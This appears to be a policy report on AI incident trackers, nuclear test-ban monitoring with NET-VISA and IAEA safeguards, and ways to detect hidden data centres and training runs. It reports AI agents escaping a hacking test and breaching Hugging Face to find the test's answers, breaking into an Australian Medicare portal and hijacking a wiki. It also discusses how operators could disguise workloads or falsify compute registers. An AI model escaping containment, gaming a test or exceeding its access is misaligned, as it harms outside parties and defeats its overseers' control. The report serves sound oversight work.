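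Next, the models classify the full text of each article, and each event takes the most common label among its articles. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard.

A third OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in the country, the people affected, the type of harm and the severity. It uses three articles from different outlets, chosen by each outlet's rank in its own country. Finally, software finds the ten existing summaries closest in meaning to the new one, and o3-mini checks whether any describes the same case. If none does, the monitor adds a new entry.

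The OECD does not describe any stage where a person checks entries, and its methodology does not report how often the system misses incidents or raises false alarms. The methodology puts the number of new entries at around 10 a day in one passage and 30 in another. It may also be out of date, because explanations on the live site use categories it does not mention, such as "complementary information".

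Those explanations, which a model writes for every entry, do let readers spot some mistakes. In November 2026 the monitor classed large layoffs at the software company SAP as an incident, although SAP was only considering them. According to the explanation in OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), a security flaw was an incident even though nobody had confirmed that anyone exploited it. By the OECD's own definitions, both look more like hazards.

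### One hack in three records

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the test's answers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible.

The OECD monitor has at least six entries on this hack. The first, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), appeared on 21 July and classed the hack as disruption of critical infrastructure. Its severity field reads "AI incident", which repeats the label without grading the harm. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) appeared on 25 July, dated the attack to 11–13 July and classed it as harm to property. *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering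 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) appeared a day later and dated the attack to 22 July, by which time OpenAI had already admitted to it.

Three more entries had appeared by 6 August: *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer*, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* and *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face*. They contain some new facts, including further victims, but anyone counting entries would count the Hugging Face hack six times.

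The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. Newspapers cover a serious incident for weeks, so the worst incidents will tend to produce the most duplicates.

The AI Incident Database relies on human editors to review reports from experts and the public. Its *Incident 1604* gathers 12 reports on the hack into one record. The editor, Daniel Atherton, dated the incident to 11 July and noted that he had inferred this from Hugging Face's account. His timeline runs to 25 September, when outside researchers published a reconstruction of the attack, and in it he notes that nobody had confirmed whether some of the agents' attempts succeeded. The OECD's system, by contrast, writes its summary when it creates the entry, so an early mistake can stay there.

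The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a language model to classify entries in the AI Incident Database, as well as AI laws. The database's page for the Hugging Face hack shows no MIT classification, but the page for *Incident 1228* does. In that incident, a contractor for an Australian state agency uploaded the personal details of up to 3,000 people to ChatGPT. The model classified it as a loss of privacy, with overreliance on AI as a secondary risk. The record also gives the version of the model's instructions and the number of times the model has classified the incident, and it shows that nobody had corrected the result. The OECD's entries don't include this kind of history.

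### MIT's test on ten incidents

Classifying incidents by hand is slow. According to the AI Incident Database, one of its classification schemes has two annotators from CSET judge each incident independently before colleagues review their work. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that they had finished 214 incidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, MIT's model has classified 1,600.

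The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. The reviewers first worked alone and often disagreed about how serious the harm was. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.31. They then settled their differences to produce an answer key.

The models did worst at assigning the EU AI Act's risk levels, where four of the eight agreed with the key less than they would have by chance. The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 study the mistakes and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With these, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two reviewers on all five classification schemes.

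This standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because the team compared the models with the key but the reviewers with each other. The reviewers wrote the key, so each probably agreed with it more than with the other reviewer. The team also tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents that had prompted them. It plans a larger study and will hold some incidents back for checking.

Even a perfect score for MIT's model would be weak evidence of how well the OECD's monitor works. MIT's model classifies incidents that human editors have already accepted, while the OECD's models must first pick out a small number of incidents and hazards from about 1,000 events a day. The two systems also use different models and instructions.

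### What the counts measure

The OECD's *AI Incidents* reports an exponential increase in incidents, but according to the front page of the OECD's monitor, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true if AI news has grown even faster than incidents. Neither figure shows whether AI is becoming more dangerous per use, because nobody divides the number of incidents by how much people use the systems.

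Press attention also affects which harms appear. About half of the incidents in MIT's data now involve systems that generate video, voice or images, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Journalists can find and explain a fake video of a prime minister much more easily than a biased model inside a bank, which is hard to notice even for the people it turns down. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, uses the monitor more cautiously by sorting its contents into 14 themes and tracking each theme's share of coverage.

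Many entries don't describe an event that an engineer would investigate. Of 18 entries dated 26 and 27 November 2026, at least ten were hazards, and six of those were warnings or forecasts, such as the Pope's warning about military AI and JP Morgan's prediction of job losses. The count can therefore rise when public figures and companies issue more warnings and forecasts.

The same 18 entries came from 12 countries, including Brazil, Estonia and South Korea, so the monitor reaches beyond the English-speaking press. None came from Africa or China. Eighteen entries are too few to measure coverage, and the OECD's methodology doesn't list the languages the monitor covers or report how well the models work in each. A country may have few entries because its AI is safe or because few journalists there write about AI.

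Changes in the classifier are harder for a reader to notice. The OECD switched from older machine-learning methods to language models in November 2024 and is still reclassifying earlier entries. Suppose 10 of each day's 1,000 AI events are incidents or hazards, and the classifier finds them all. If a new version also wrongly accepts 1% of the other 990, the daily count roughly doubles even though the actual number of incidents and hazards is the same. The OECD could guard against this by running the old and new versions on the same month of news and publishing both counts.

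### False and planted stories

The OECD's models classify articles by whether they describe harm, but the published method includes no check on whether the articles are true. The OECD states that it doesn't independently verify the information. Using reputable outlets and several articles for each event helps, but if three newspapers repeat the same false report and one doubts it, the system will go with the majority.

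AI systems sometimes repeat fake news as fact. Chatbots have done so with false stories from the Pravda network, and the chatbot Grok repeated an invented news story about the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025. The OECD's monitor should be less exposed because its main defence is to rely on respected news outlets, whereas chatbots can draw on almost anything online. However, that defence would fail if a respected newspaper published a false story.

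A government can also get material into the monitor's record without deceiving anyone. In November 2026 an Iranian state news agency published an AI-generated video of drone attacks on the headquarters of Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, and the monitor listed it as a hazard. A state could cheaply produce such material to embarrass a rival before negotiations or to hide a real incident among trivial ones.

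Diplomats should therefore trace an entry to a first-hand source, such as a victim's statement or a court filing, before using it against anyone. The AI Incident Database makes this easier by using "reportedly" and "alleged" where a claim rests on someone's account, whereas the OECD's summaries often present the claim as fact.

### The breach nobody reported for 83 days

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents released to parliament:

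| Date | Event | Days since breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date, after reviewing billions of runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia, which runs the portal, notices the email | 84 |
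| 15 September | Its security team confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

The email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. Even a news monitor that made no errors would have shown nothing about it for more than three months.

Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that the agent saw aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data, and that the acting prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". But ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Australia's security agencies had not detected the breach either, and that an inquiry will examine why. The ABC article dates the breach to 18 July, a month later than the documents do, so a model that relied on it would have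 recorded the wrong date.

OpenAI had also been slow to disclose another incident. It did not confirm that its agents had hijacked a German wiki until Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026). Companies also rarely add to the public record after an incident is reported. The AI Incident Database began collecting official responses from developers and deployers but received very few, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), an analysis of 962 incidents.

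### What a duty to report would add

Mandatory reporting could capture incidents that never make the news. The OECD has prepared a common reporting framework that reduces 88 possible criteria to 29, seven of them compulsory in every report. Governments can share this form, but companies have to fill it in only if a law requires it. The OECD is also developing a way for people to report incidents directly to the monitor. If each report had a reference number that later reports could cite, software would no longer have to infer whether six stories were about the same hack.

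Investigators also need evidence that does not fit on a form. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends specifying what information developers should keep and hand over on request. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing old runs, which it could not have done if it had deleted those records.

Some reporting duties are already in force. California's frontier AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Both duties apply only to grave harms or dangers, so the theft of aggregated health statistics would probably not have qualified. A law meant to give early warning would have to cover unauthorised access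 by an AI agent even when the damage was slight.

Australia's government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. A 15-day limit that covered the Medicare breach would have required OpenAI to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it did. The limit would not have shortened the 54 days before the reporting period began, so the law would also need to require developers to monitor what their agents do outside the company. The government would need a contact point with someone on duty, since OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours.

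OpenAI announced its own framework for disclosing such cases in September, but a company can change a voluntary policy whenever it likes. A legal duty to disclose may discourage companies from looking for incidents that could get them prosecuted. Albanese's inquiry is examining whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. To encourage companies to report incidents to the government promptly, lawmakers could reduce penalties for those that do and increase them for those that conceal incidents.

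## Machine learning in nuclear test and safeguards monitoring

An underground nuclear test inevitably shakes the ground, so other countries can detect it without relying on news reports or the tester's honesty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna has used machine learning to help detect tests since 2017. Its tool, NET-VISA, uses signals from stations around the world to infer which earthquakes and explosions have taken place. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses AI to sort documents and review surveillance video.

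### From tremors to a list of events

The test-ban treaty outlaws all nuclear explosions, and 187 states have signed it. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states all ratify it, so the monitoring system operates provisionally. The completed system will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and 293 of the stations had been installed and certified by the end of 2025, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Most stations record waves in the ground, the sea or the air. The others collect radioactive particles and gases, which help show whether an explosion was nuclear.

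Software in Vienna first picks out possible signals at each station. It then has to match signals from different stations that came from the same event, which is much harder. Since 2001 the CTBTO has used a program called Global Association, which searches a grid of points covering the Earth for combinations of signals that could have come from each point. About six hours after the data arrive, it produces a list of events for human analysts to review.

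Many of the events on this list never happened. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) studied data in which analysts had rejected more than 58% of the automatic events. One reason is that the older program uses only the stations that recorded a signal, so it can combine three unrelated signals into one event even if a sensitive station close to the supposed location recorded nothing.

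### Weighing the silent stations

NET-VISA uses Bayesian reasoning, starting with an estimate of how likely something is and adjusting it for each piece of evidence. For every possible event, it compares the explanation that the event happened and caused the signals with the explanation that it didn't happen and the signals are noise or echoes of something else.

Suppose three stations record signals that fit a single moderate event. Before looking at the signals, the odds of an event at that place and time are 1 to 50. The three signals are 10,000 times likelier if the event happened than if they are noise, so the odds become 10,000 to 50, or 200 to 1 in favour. Now suppose that four other stations were working, that each had an 80% chance of detecting such an event, and that none of them did. If the event was real, the chance of four such silences is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.0016. If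 nothing happened, silence is what one would expect. The odds therefore fall to 200 × 0.0016, or about 0.3 to 1, and NET-VISA drops the event. A program that ignored silent stations would have kept it. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the stations as independent.)

NET-VISA's calculations depend on how reliably each station detects events of different sizes and how far arrival times usually differ from the predicted times. It estimates both from the analysts' past decisions. The physics of how waves travel is built into the model.

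NET-VISA takes its starting odds partly from a map of past earthquakes, which worried some people because a state could test a weapon where earthquakes are rare. The designers therefore gave every place on Earth some chance of an event. When they ran the software on data from 2013, that year's North Korean test scored 821.5 on a logarithmic scale, and its unusual location lowered the score by only 12.7. The deduction would have been 4.4 even at the most earthquake-prone location. This is reassuring about large tests, but a small explosion that only a few stations recorded would have a much lower score, so the same deduction could matter more.

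### Far fewer misses, slightly fewer false events

*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that NET-VISA missed 60% fewer events than the older program. Later results from daily operations were similar. This table compares both programs with the analysts' official bulletin from July 2018 to July 2019:

| | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the bulletin that the program missed | 30.3% | 13.6% |
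| Events from the program that were not in the bulletin | 55.9% | 52.5% |

The second row overstates the false alarms because analysts leave some real but weak events out of the bulletin. An event must meet criteria such as detection by at least three primary stations to be included. Even so, NET-VISA did much more to reduce misses than false events.

The bulletin is also an imperfect standard for judging NET-VISA, because analysts make mistakes and by 2018 were using NET-VISA's suggestions to compile it. A fairer test used events in 2013 that seismologists had located to within 5 km using other evidence. NET-VISA found more of these than either the older program or the analysts. In an early trial, two analysts re-examined three days of data with 116 extra suggestions from NET-VISA. They judged 42 of the suggestions to be real events that the original review had missed, although only six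 met the criteria for the bulletin.

Analysts had already been finding many of the events the older program missed by searching the recordings themselves, so their final list improved less than the table might suggest. In the 1,200 days after all analysts began using NET-VISA, their full list of events, including the weak ones, was 4.6% longer than in the 1,200 days before, or about seven more events a day. Natural changes in earthquake activity may account for some of the increase.

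Nearly all these events are earthquakes. Nuclear tests are too rare to measure how well the software detects them. According to CTBTO (2025), the monitoring system detected all six declared tests this century. However, six successes are consistent with a true detection rate as low as 61%. The older program was good enough to find those six. NET-VISA's advantage should matter most for smaller explosions, but there are no confirmed examples to test it on.

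### Sixteen years from poster to approval

Researchers first presented the idea behind NET-VISA on a conference poster in 2009. The software began producing its own daily list of events in July 2017, and two analysts tested it. From January 2018 all analysts used it, but only after they had finished reviewing the older program's list. They then pressed a button to see events that NET-VISA had found and the older program had not, so if NET-VISA failed, they lost only those extra suggestions.

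The CTBTO reports that in 2025 a working group of the member states approved NET-VISA's list as the new starting point for the analysts' review. Experts had worried that a program that retrained itself every week might train badly and disrupt operations. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, by Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, describes the more stable version that the states approved, which learns from about ten years of data instead. In a test on roughly eight weeks of events, the share it found rose slightly, from 77% to 78%.

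Shashkin and colleagues count a miss as roughly ten times as bad as a false event. Taken literally, this ratio means analysts should see any event with more than a one in eleven chance of being real. Such a low threshold is sensible only because a false event takes up just a few minutes of an analyst's time. The same threshold would be reckless if each false event led directly to an accusation against a state.

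Analysts still review every event before it enters the bulletin. They correct arrival times, reject false events and separate signals that the software has wrongly combined. They also search for events that the software missed. Ali and Alamneh's *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes* found that these searches, some of which use NET-VISA, supply about 17% of the events in the final bulletin. The CTBTO gives its data and results to the member states, which decide for themselves whether a state has broken the treaty.

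### Surveillance video and open sources at the IAEA

The IAEA maintained more than 1,300 cameras at nuclear facilities in 2021. Inspectors review the footage to confirm that nobody has moved or handled nuclear material without declaring it. Park, Smith and Moeslinger report in *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* that reviewing one month of video from some facilities takes several person-days. They tried to shorten the work with YOLOv3, an image-recognition model that is now several generations old. Rocchi, John and Moeslinger worked with a group of inspectors to build similar models into the review software, so that inspectors could see the models' results while watching the footage.

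Some AI tools are already in use. The IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop* report describes benefits in data analysis and video review, and predicts that these will grow. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* maintains that AI saves the European Union's own inspectors time without reducing the quality of their results. Quality is harder to measure than time saved, because it depends on whether the tool would notice a diversion, and footage of real diversions is extremely scarce.

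Even ordinary training images are hard to get. In 2023 Sandia National Laboratories in the United States released a dataset of uranium containers that mixes real photographs with artificial ones, because so few real images were public, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Artificial intelligence and its convergence with nuclear safety, security and safeguards*. By contrast, the CTBTO's official bulletins list 815,005 events from 2000 to 2024. The IAEA could partly make up for the shortage by staging forbidden movements of empty containers and counting how many the tool missed.

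The agency also has a database of open sources. According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), software collects news, scientific papers, social media posts and other material twice a day, and an AI model ranks each item by likely relevance. An analyst responsible for the country then confirms or discards each item and corrects its labels, spending between five minutes and an hour a day on the database. The OECD does not describe a human check of this kind for its incident monitor.

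Participants in an IAEA technical meeting concluded that AI could become a "smart aid" but would not replace inspectors, and that developers of surveillance tools need to penalise missed detections. An inspector who relies on AI to choose which footage to watch may never see what it missed. According to Krawec, the IAEA reaches a conclusion about each state roughly once a year by comparing what the state declares with what inspectors find and with outside information. An error in one source may therefore appear as a conflict with another, and somebody has to judge which is right.

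### Three inspections or seven

Better detection can make an agreement easier to reach, but governments still have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete test ban in early 1963, seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. On-site inspections could settle doubtful cases, but they could also serve as cover for spying. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements rather than technical results. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

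Detection and inspection can substitute for each other. Suppose seismologists cannot explain 100 tremors a year and one of them is an illegal test. If inspectors choose sites at random, seven visits give them a 7% chance of reaching the right one, and three visits a 3% chance. If better instruments and software reduced the unexplained tremors to ten, three visits would give a 30% chance, far more than the Americans would have got from seven visits before the improvement.

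Whether 30% is enough is a political question. A government that expects its rival to cheat may want more, while one that fears spies may consider even three visits too many. Daley adds that even with better detection, domestic opponents of an agreement can use any remaining uncertainty to demand further assurance.

The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, told reporters that the system can detect explosions equivalent to 500 tons of TNT or more, the Namibian Broadcasting Corporation (2026) reported. The treaty bans explosions of any size, so the system may miss some smaller banned tests. The stated limit does not support Floyd's 2025 claim that the system would detect any nuclear weapon test anywhere.

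On-site inspections are meant to settle the remaining doubts, but the CTBTO can only practise them until the treaty enters into force. After that, a state would request an inspection and the CTBTO's Executive Council would have to approve it, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*.

### Who carries out inspections

*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), a study for a research sprint at Uppsala University, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms-control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements among several states, the parties inspected one another in 53% of the mechanisms, a body created by the treaty carried out the inspections in 26%, and an existing outside body did so in 21%.

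International bodies handled nine of the 13 mechanisms for one party to challenge another's compliance, but only 21% of all mechanisms. Thirteen is a small number, and the data cover what the agreements provided for, which may differ from what worked. Still, the pattern makes sense, because an accusation is more credible when it does not come only from a rival.

Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral arrangements for AI while preparing an international inspectorate for later. If the United States and China inspected each other, each could analyse the evidence with its own software and keep its methods secret. An international inspectorate, however, would need tools that both countries accepted, as the CTBTO's members accepted NET-VISA.

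### Which conditions hold for AI

NET-VISA works on a physical signal that a state cannot easily suppress. Training a frontier model also has physical effects because it requires many chips and a lot of electricity, and Daley considers computing the easiest thing to monitor. Large data centres and training runs therefore also give off signals that are fairly hard to suppress, although detecting undeclared ones is a harder problem. There is no comparable signal for what a model can do or how a company uses it. For example, two models could draw the same amount of power in training even if only one could help build a weapon.

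**A long record of labelled events** is mostly missing for AI governance. No AI treaty exists, so there are no confirmed violations to learn from. The CTBTO also had few violations to learn from, but it had hundreds of thousands of earthquakes that produced similar signals. Declared training runs could play the same role. An inspectorate could collect records of legitimate runs, test whether its software recognised them, and ask companies to stage a few forbidden ones. These records would go out of date much faster than seismic data, because AI companies regularly adopt new chips and training methods. Ten years of data make NET-VISA more stable because earthquakes and wave travel times barely change in a decade.

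**Shared data** allowed member states to check NET-VISA for themselves. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2023), of the government agency Geoscience Australia, confirmed that it did better than the older program. They also found that some of its events did not meet the bulletin's criteria, and that applying the criteria lowered its performance by 5%. Cohen and colleagues, including two from Israel's national data centre, used past CTBTO bulletins to develop a simpler way of screening events, which lets experts see why the software flags an event as doubtful.

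Such openness carries little risk in seismology because the recordings mostly reveal earthquakes, but detailed records of a training run could expose a company's methods or a state's military plans. Daley points out that software that is better at finding violations may also infer more secrets from the same records. Full openness is not essential, since states accept the IAEA's conclusions without seeing all of one another's confidential declarations. But this requires an inspectorate that states trust, and there is none for AI. Krawec therefore thinks confidential inventories of AI hardware are unlikely to be adopted in the near term. She considers a public database of open sources on AI, modelled on the IAEA's, much more feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

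The final condition is **independence from what the tool monitors**. A state could interfere with the CTBTO stations on its territory, but it would also have to contend with stations in other countries. The CTBTO developed NET-VISA with academics and a small software company rather than getting it from a weapons programme. An AI treaty body that bought its monitoring tools from a frontier company would lack this independence. It may not need to buy from one, because NET-VISA is a specialised statistical program, much simpler than a frontier model. The body could commission a similar program to analyse electricity or chip records and let every party inspect the code.

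## Detecting undeclared data centres and training runs

A limit on large training runs would need a detection system like the seismic network that monitors the nuclear test ban, because a state that broke the limit would not announce it. No such limit exists, but in July 2026 many of the people who build frontier models asked for tools that could make one possible.

The statement "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the full text, which 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by then. They warn that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they ask the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools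 needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By 4 August, more than 1,300 people had signed, according to the US congressman Gottheimer (2026) in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*.

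An early count quoted by thezvi put the signatories at about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so the request comes partly from companies that a limit would bind. In a September letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a pacing framework among themselves immediately. Whoever sets the pace, each company or country will want proof that its rivals have slowed down too.

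### Following the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into two tasks. Inspectors must check that declared work matches the operator's description and follows the rules, and that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to detect undeclared data centres and training runs. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Developers will probably be able to get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, but governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews with relatively little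 preparation. Satellite images only supplement these six methods.

Scher and Thiergart would also rather track chips than search for secret buildings. The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow, so inspectors could record chips as they leave the factory. They would then count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. Inspectors could also check roughly where new chips were by timing their replies to servers in known places. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server, because its signal cannot travel faster than light. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies the chip.

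Chips sold before the agreement would be harder to trace. Inspectors would need to find them by looking for undeclared data centres.

### How Epoch AI finds data centres

The research group Epoch AI already tracks data centres using public information. According to its *Methodology*, staff start with news reports, company announcements and existing databases, then search satellite images by eye. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large area of freshly cleared land there and recognised the buildings as similar to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, a data centre has cooling units on or around the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby.

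The AI tools work mainly on text. Epoch AI's staff use them to find local permit databases, search the documents and look for company statements online. If the images don't reveal a site, these searches often turn up a more precise address.

Epoch AI's staff then estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI has learned the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. Its power estimates are less certain, and it expects 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

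As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. This share is not a detection rate, because Epoch AI leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and concentrates on the United States. It also looks mainly for data centres whose owners have little reason to hide them. A treaty body would face harder cases, but it could also demand documents that Epoch AI can't see.

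Sites below 100 megawatts are easier to overlook but can still support large training runs. A 20-megawatt site could hold about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at 40% of their top speed, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in about three months. Until January 2025, American developers had to report training runs above that size.

Satellite images are more useful for checking what a company has declared. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements with images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, and finds inconsistencies. The images can show construction and cooling equipment but not the number or type of chips inside. The largest sites take more than a few months to build, which gives inspectors some warning, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that they now go from empty land to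 operation in under two years.

An image-recognition model could extend this work by scanning whole countries for cleared land and rows of cooling units, then sending the most likely sites to analysts. It would need training examples from many regions. For example, substations in China and the United Arab Emirates are often indoors, so a model trained on American sites might miss them.

### Telling training from other work

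Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know what its chips are doing. Most chips in a legal data centre may be answering users' questions, which is called inference. In training, the chips process data, work out how to change the model and update it. This cycle repeats many thousands of times and affects how much power the chips draw.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The update at the end of each training step was especially easy to recognise. But they tested only one chip, and a treaty body would need physical access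 to every chip it wanted to measure this way.

Nvidia chips also report their power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected these readings once a second from 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at telling training from other work. It missed 1.1% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work.

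Detection would be less reliable in practice than in the experiment, where training made up 62% of the runs. If training made up only 1% of the work in a group of data centres, the same error rates would make about three in four alarms false. The readings also come from chips that the operator controls, so inspectors would need tamper-proof hardware to trust them. A determined state could also disguise its activity. On the hardest disguised workloads, accuracy ranged from 43% to 87%.

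A meter outside the operator's control avoids the need to trust the chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for signs of training in the power use of a whole facility. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange results, which gives the facility's power use a regular rhythm. A statistical method borrowed from sonar tracked this rhythm. In five-minute samples, it detected at least 96% of ordinary training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, using only two power readings a second.

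The data were simulated, since companies keep such measurements private. Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high for continuous monitoring, because a day contains 288 five-minute samples and each innocent facility would cause about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence over a whole day, after which only three of 2,000 simulated innocent facilities had set off an alarm. The rate might be higher for real facilities, because some innocent work has a similar rhythm. If that work ran all day, every sample would be misread in the same way, and combining them would not correct the error.

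Network traffic could provide further evidence. Baker and colleagues propose devices that would intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the declared work, but suitable devices and methods of analysis still need to be developed. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the traffic instead. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but a slow connection to the outside. The outside connection would be fast enough for answering text questions but too slow for efficient training with other groups. Inspectors would then have to check cables and equipment but depend less on a classifier.

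Recognising a training run is not enough to tell whether it breaks the agreement, because a limit on large runs allows small ones and the rhythm of power use does not show a run's total computation.

### Accounting for the chips' time

Compute accounting is used to rule out training runs above a certain size. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors verify enough of it to show that the unverified chip time is too short for a forbidden run.

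A hypothetical data centre with 10,000 H100 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. A forbidden training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 35 million chip-hours at 40% of top speed. If inspectors can verify 80 million chip-hours of permitted work, only 7.6 million remain, so the site cannot have completed a forbidden run on its own. However, ten such sites would have 76 million unverified chip-hours between them, enough for two forbidden runs. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to get better at training one model across many data centres, so inspectors would have to add up the unverified chip-hours across all sites.

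Inspectors could check declared work by repeating only a sample of it. The operator could save copies of a model at regular points during training, and inspectors could pick a stretch at random, re-run it from one saved copy and see whether the result matches the next. To hide 35 million chip-hours at the invented site, the operator would have to falsify 40% of its register. If each re-run reliably exposes a false entry, ten random checks would catch the operator with a probability of 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%. Spreading the run over ten sites would reduce the falsified share of each register to 4%, but ten checks at each site, 100 in total, would still have a 98% chance of finding at least one false entry.

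Re-running also involves difficulties that this arithmetic leaves out. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different equipment, so inspectors need to know how much difference to allow. Baker and colleagues also list detecting false records designed to pass such a check as an unsolved problem. Inspectors also need the developer's model, data and code, which are some of its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart propose doing the work in a data centre that every party trusts not to leak, and call this "a tall order". Using an AI to inspect the confidential data might reduce how much of it people had to see.

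Power meters alone are a poor way to check whether the register is accurate. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much energy Nvidia's A100 chips use for different calculations. The amount varies so much that, in the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's rated capacity. Re-running the declared work, together with other restrictions, reduced this to about 6% at best. At the hypothetical site, 6% of a year's rated capacity would be about 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations, so a state would need at least three such sites to hide a forbidden run.

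### Which steps need AI

| Step | What AI tools could do | What people and hardware have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Find data centres | Search permits and news, screen satellite images | Confirm each site from images, documents or a visit |
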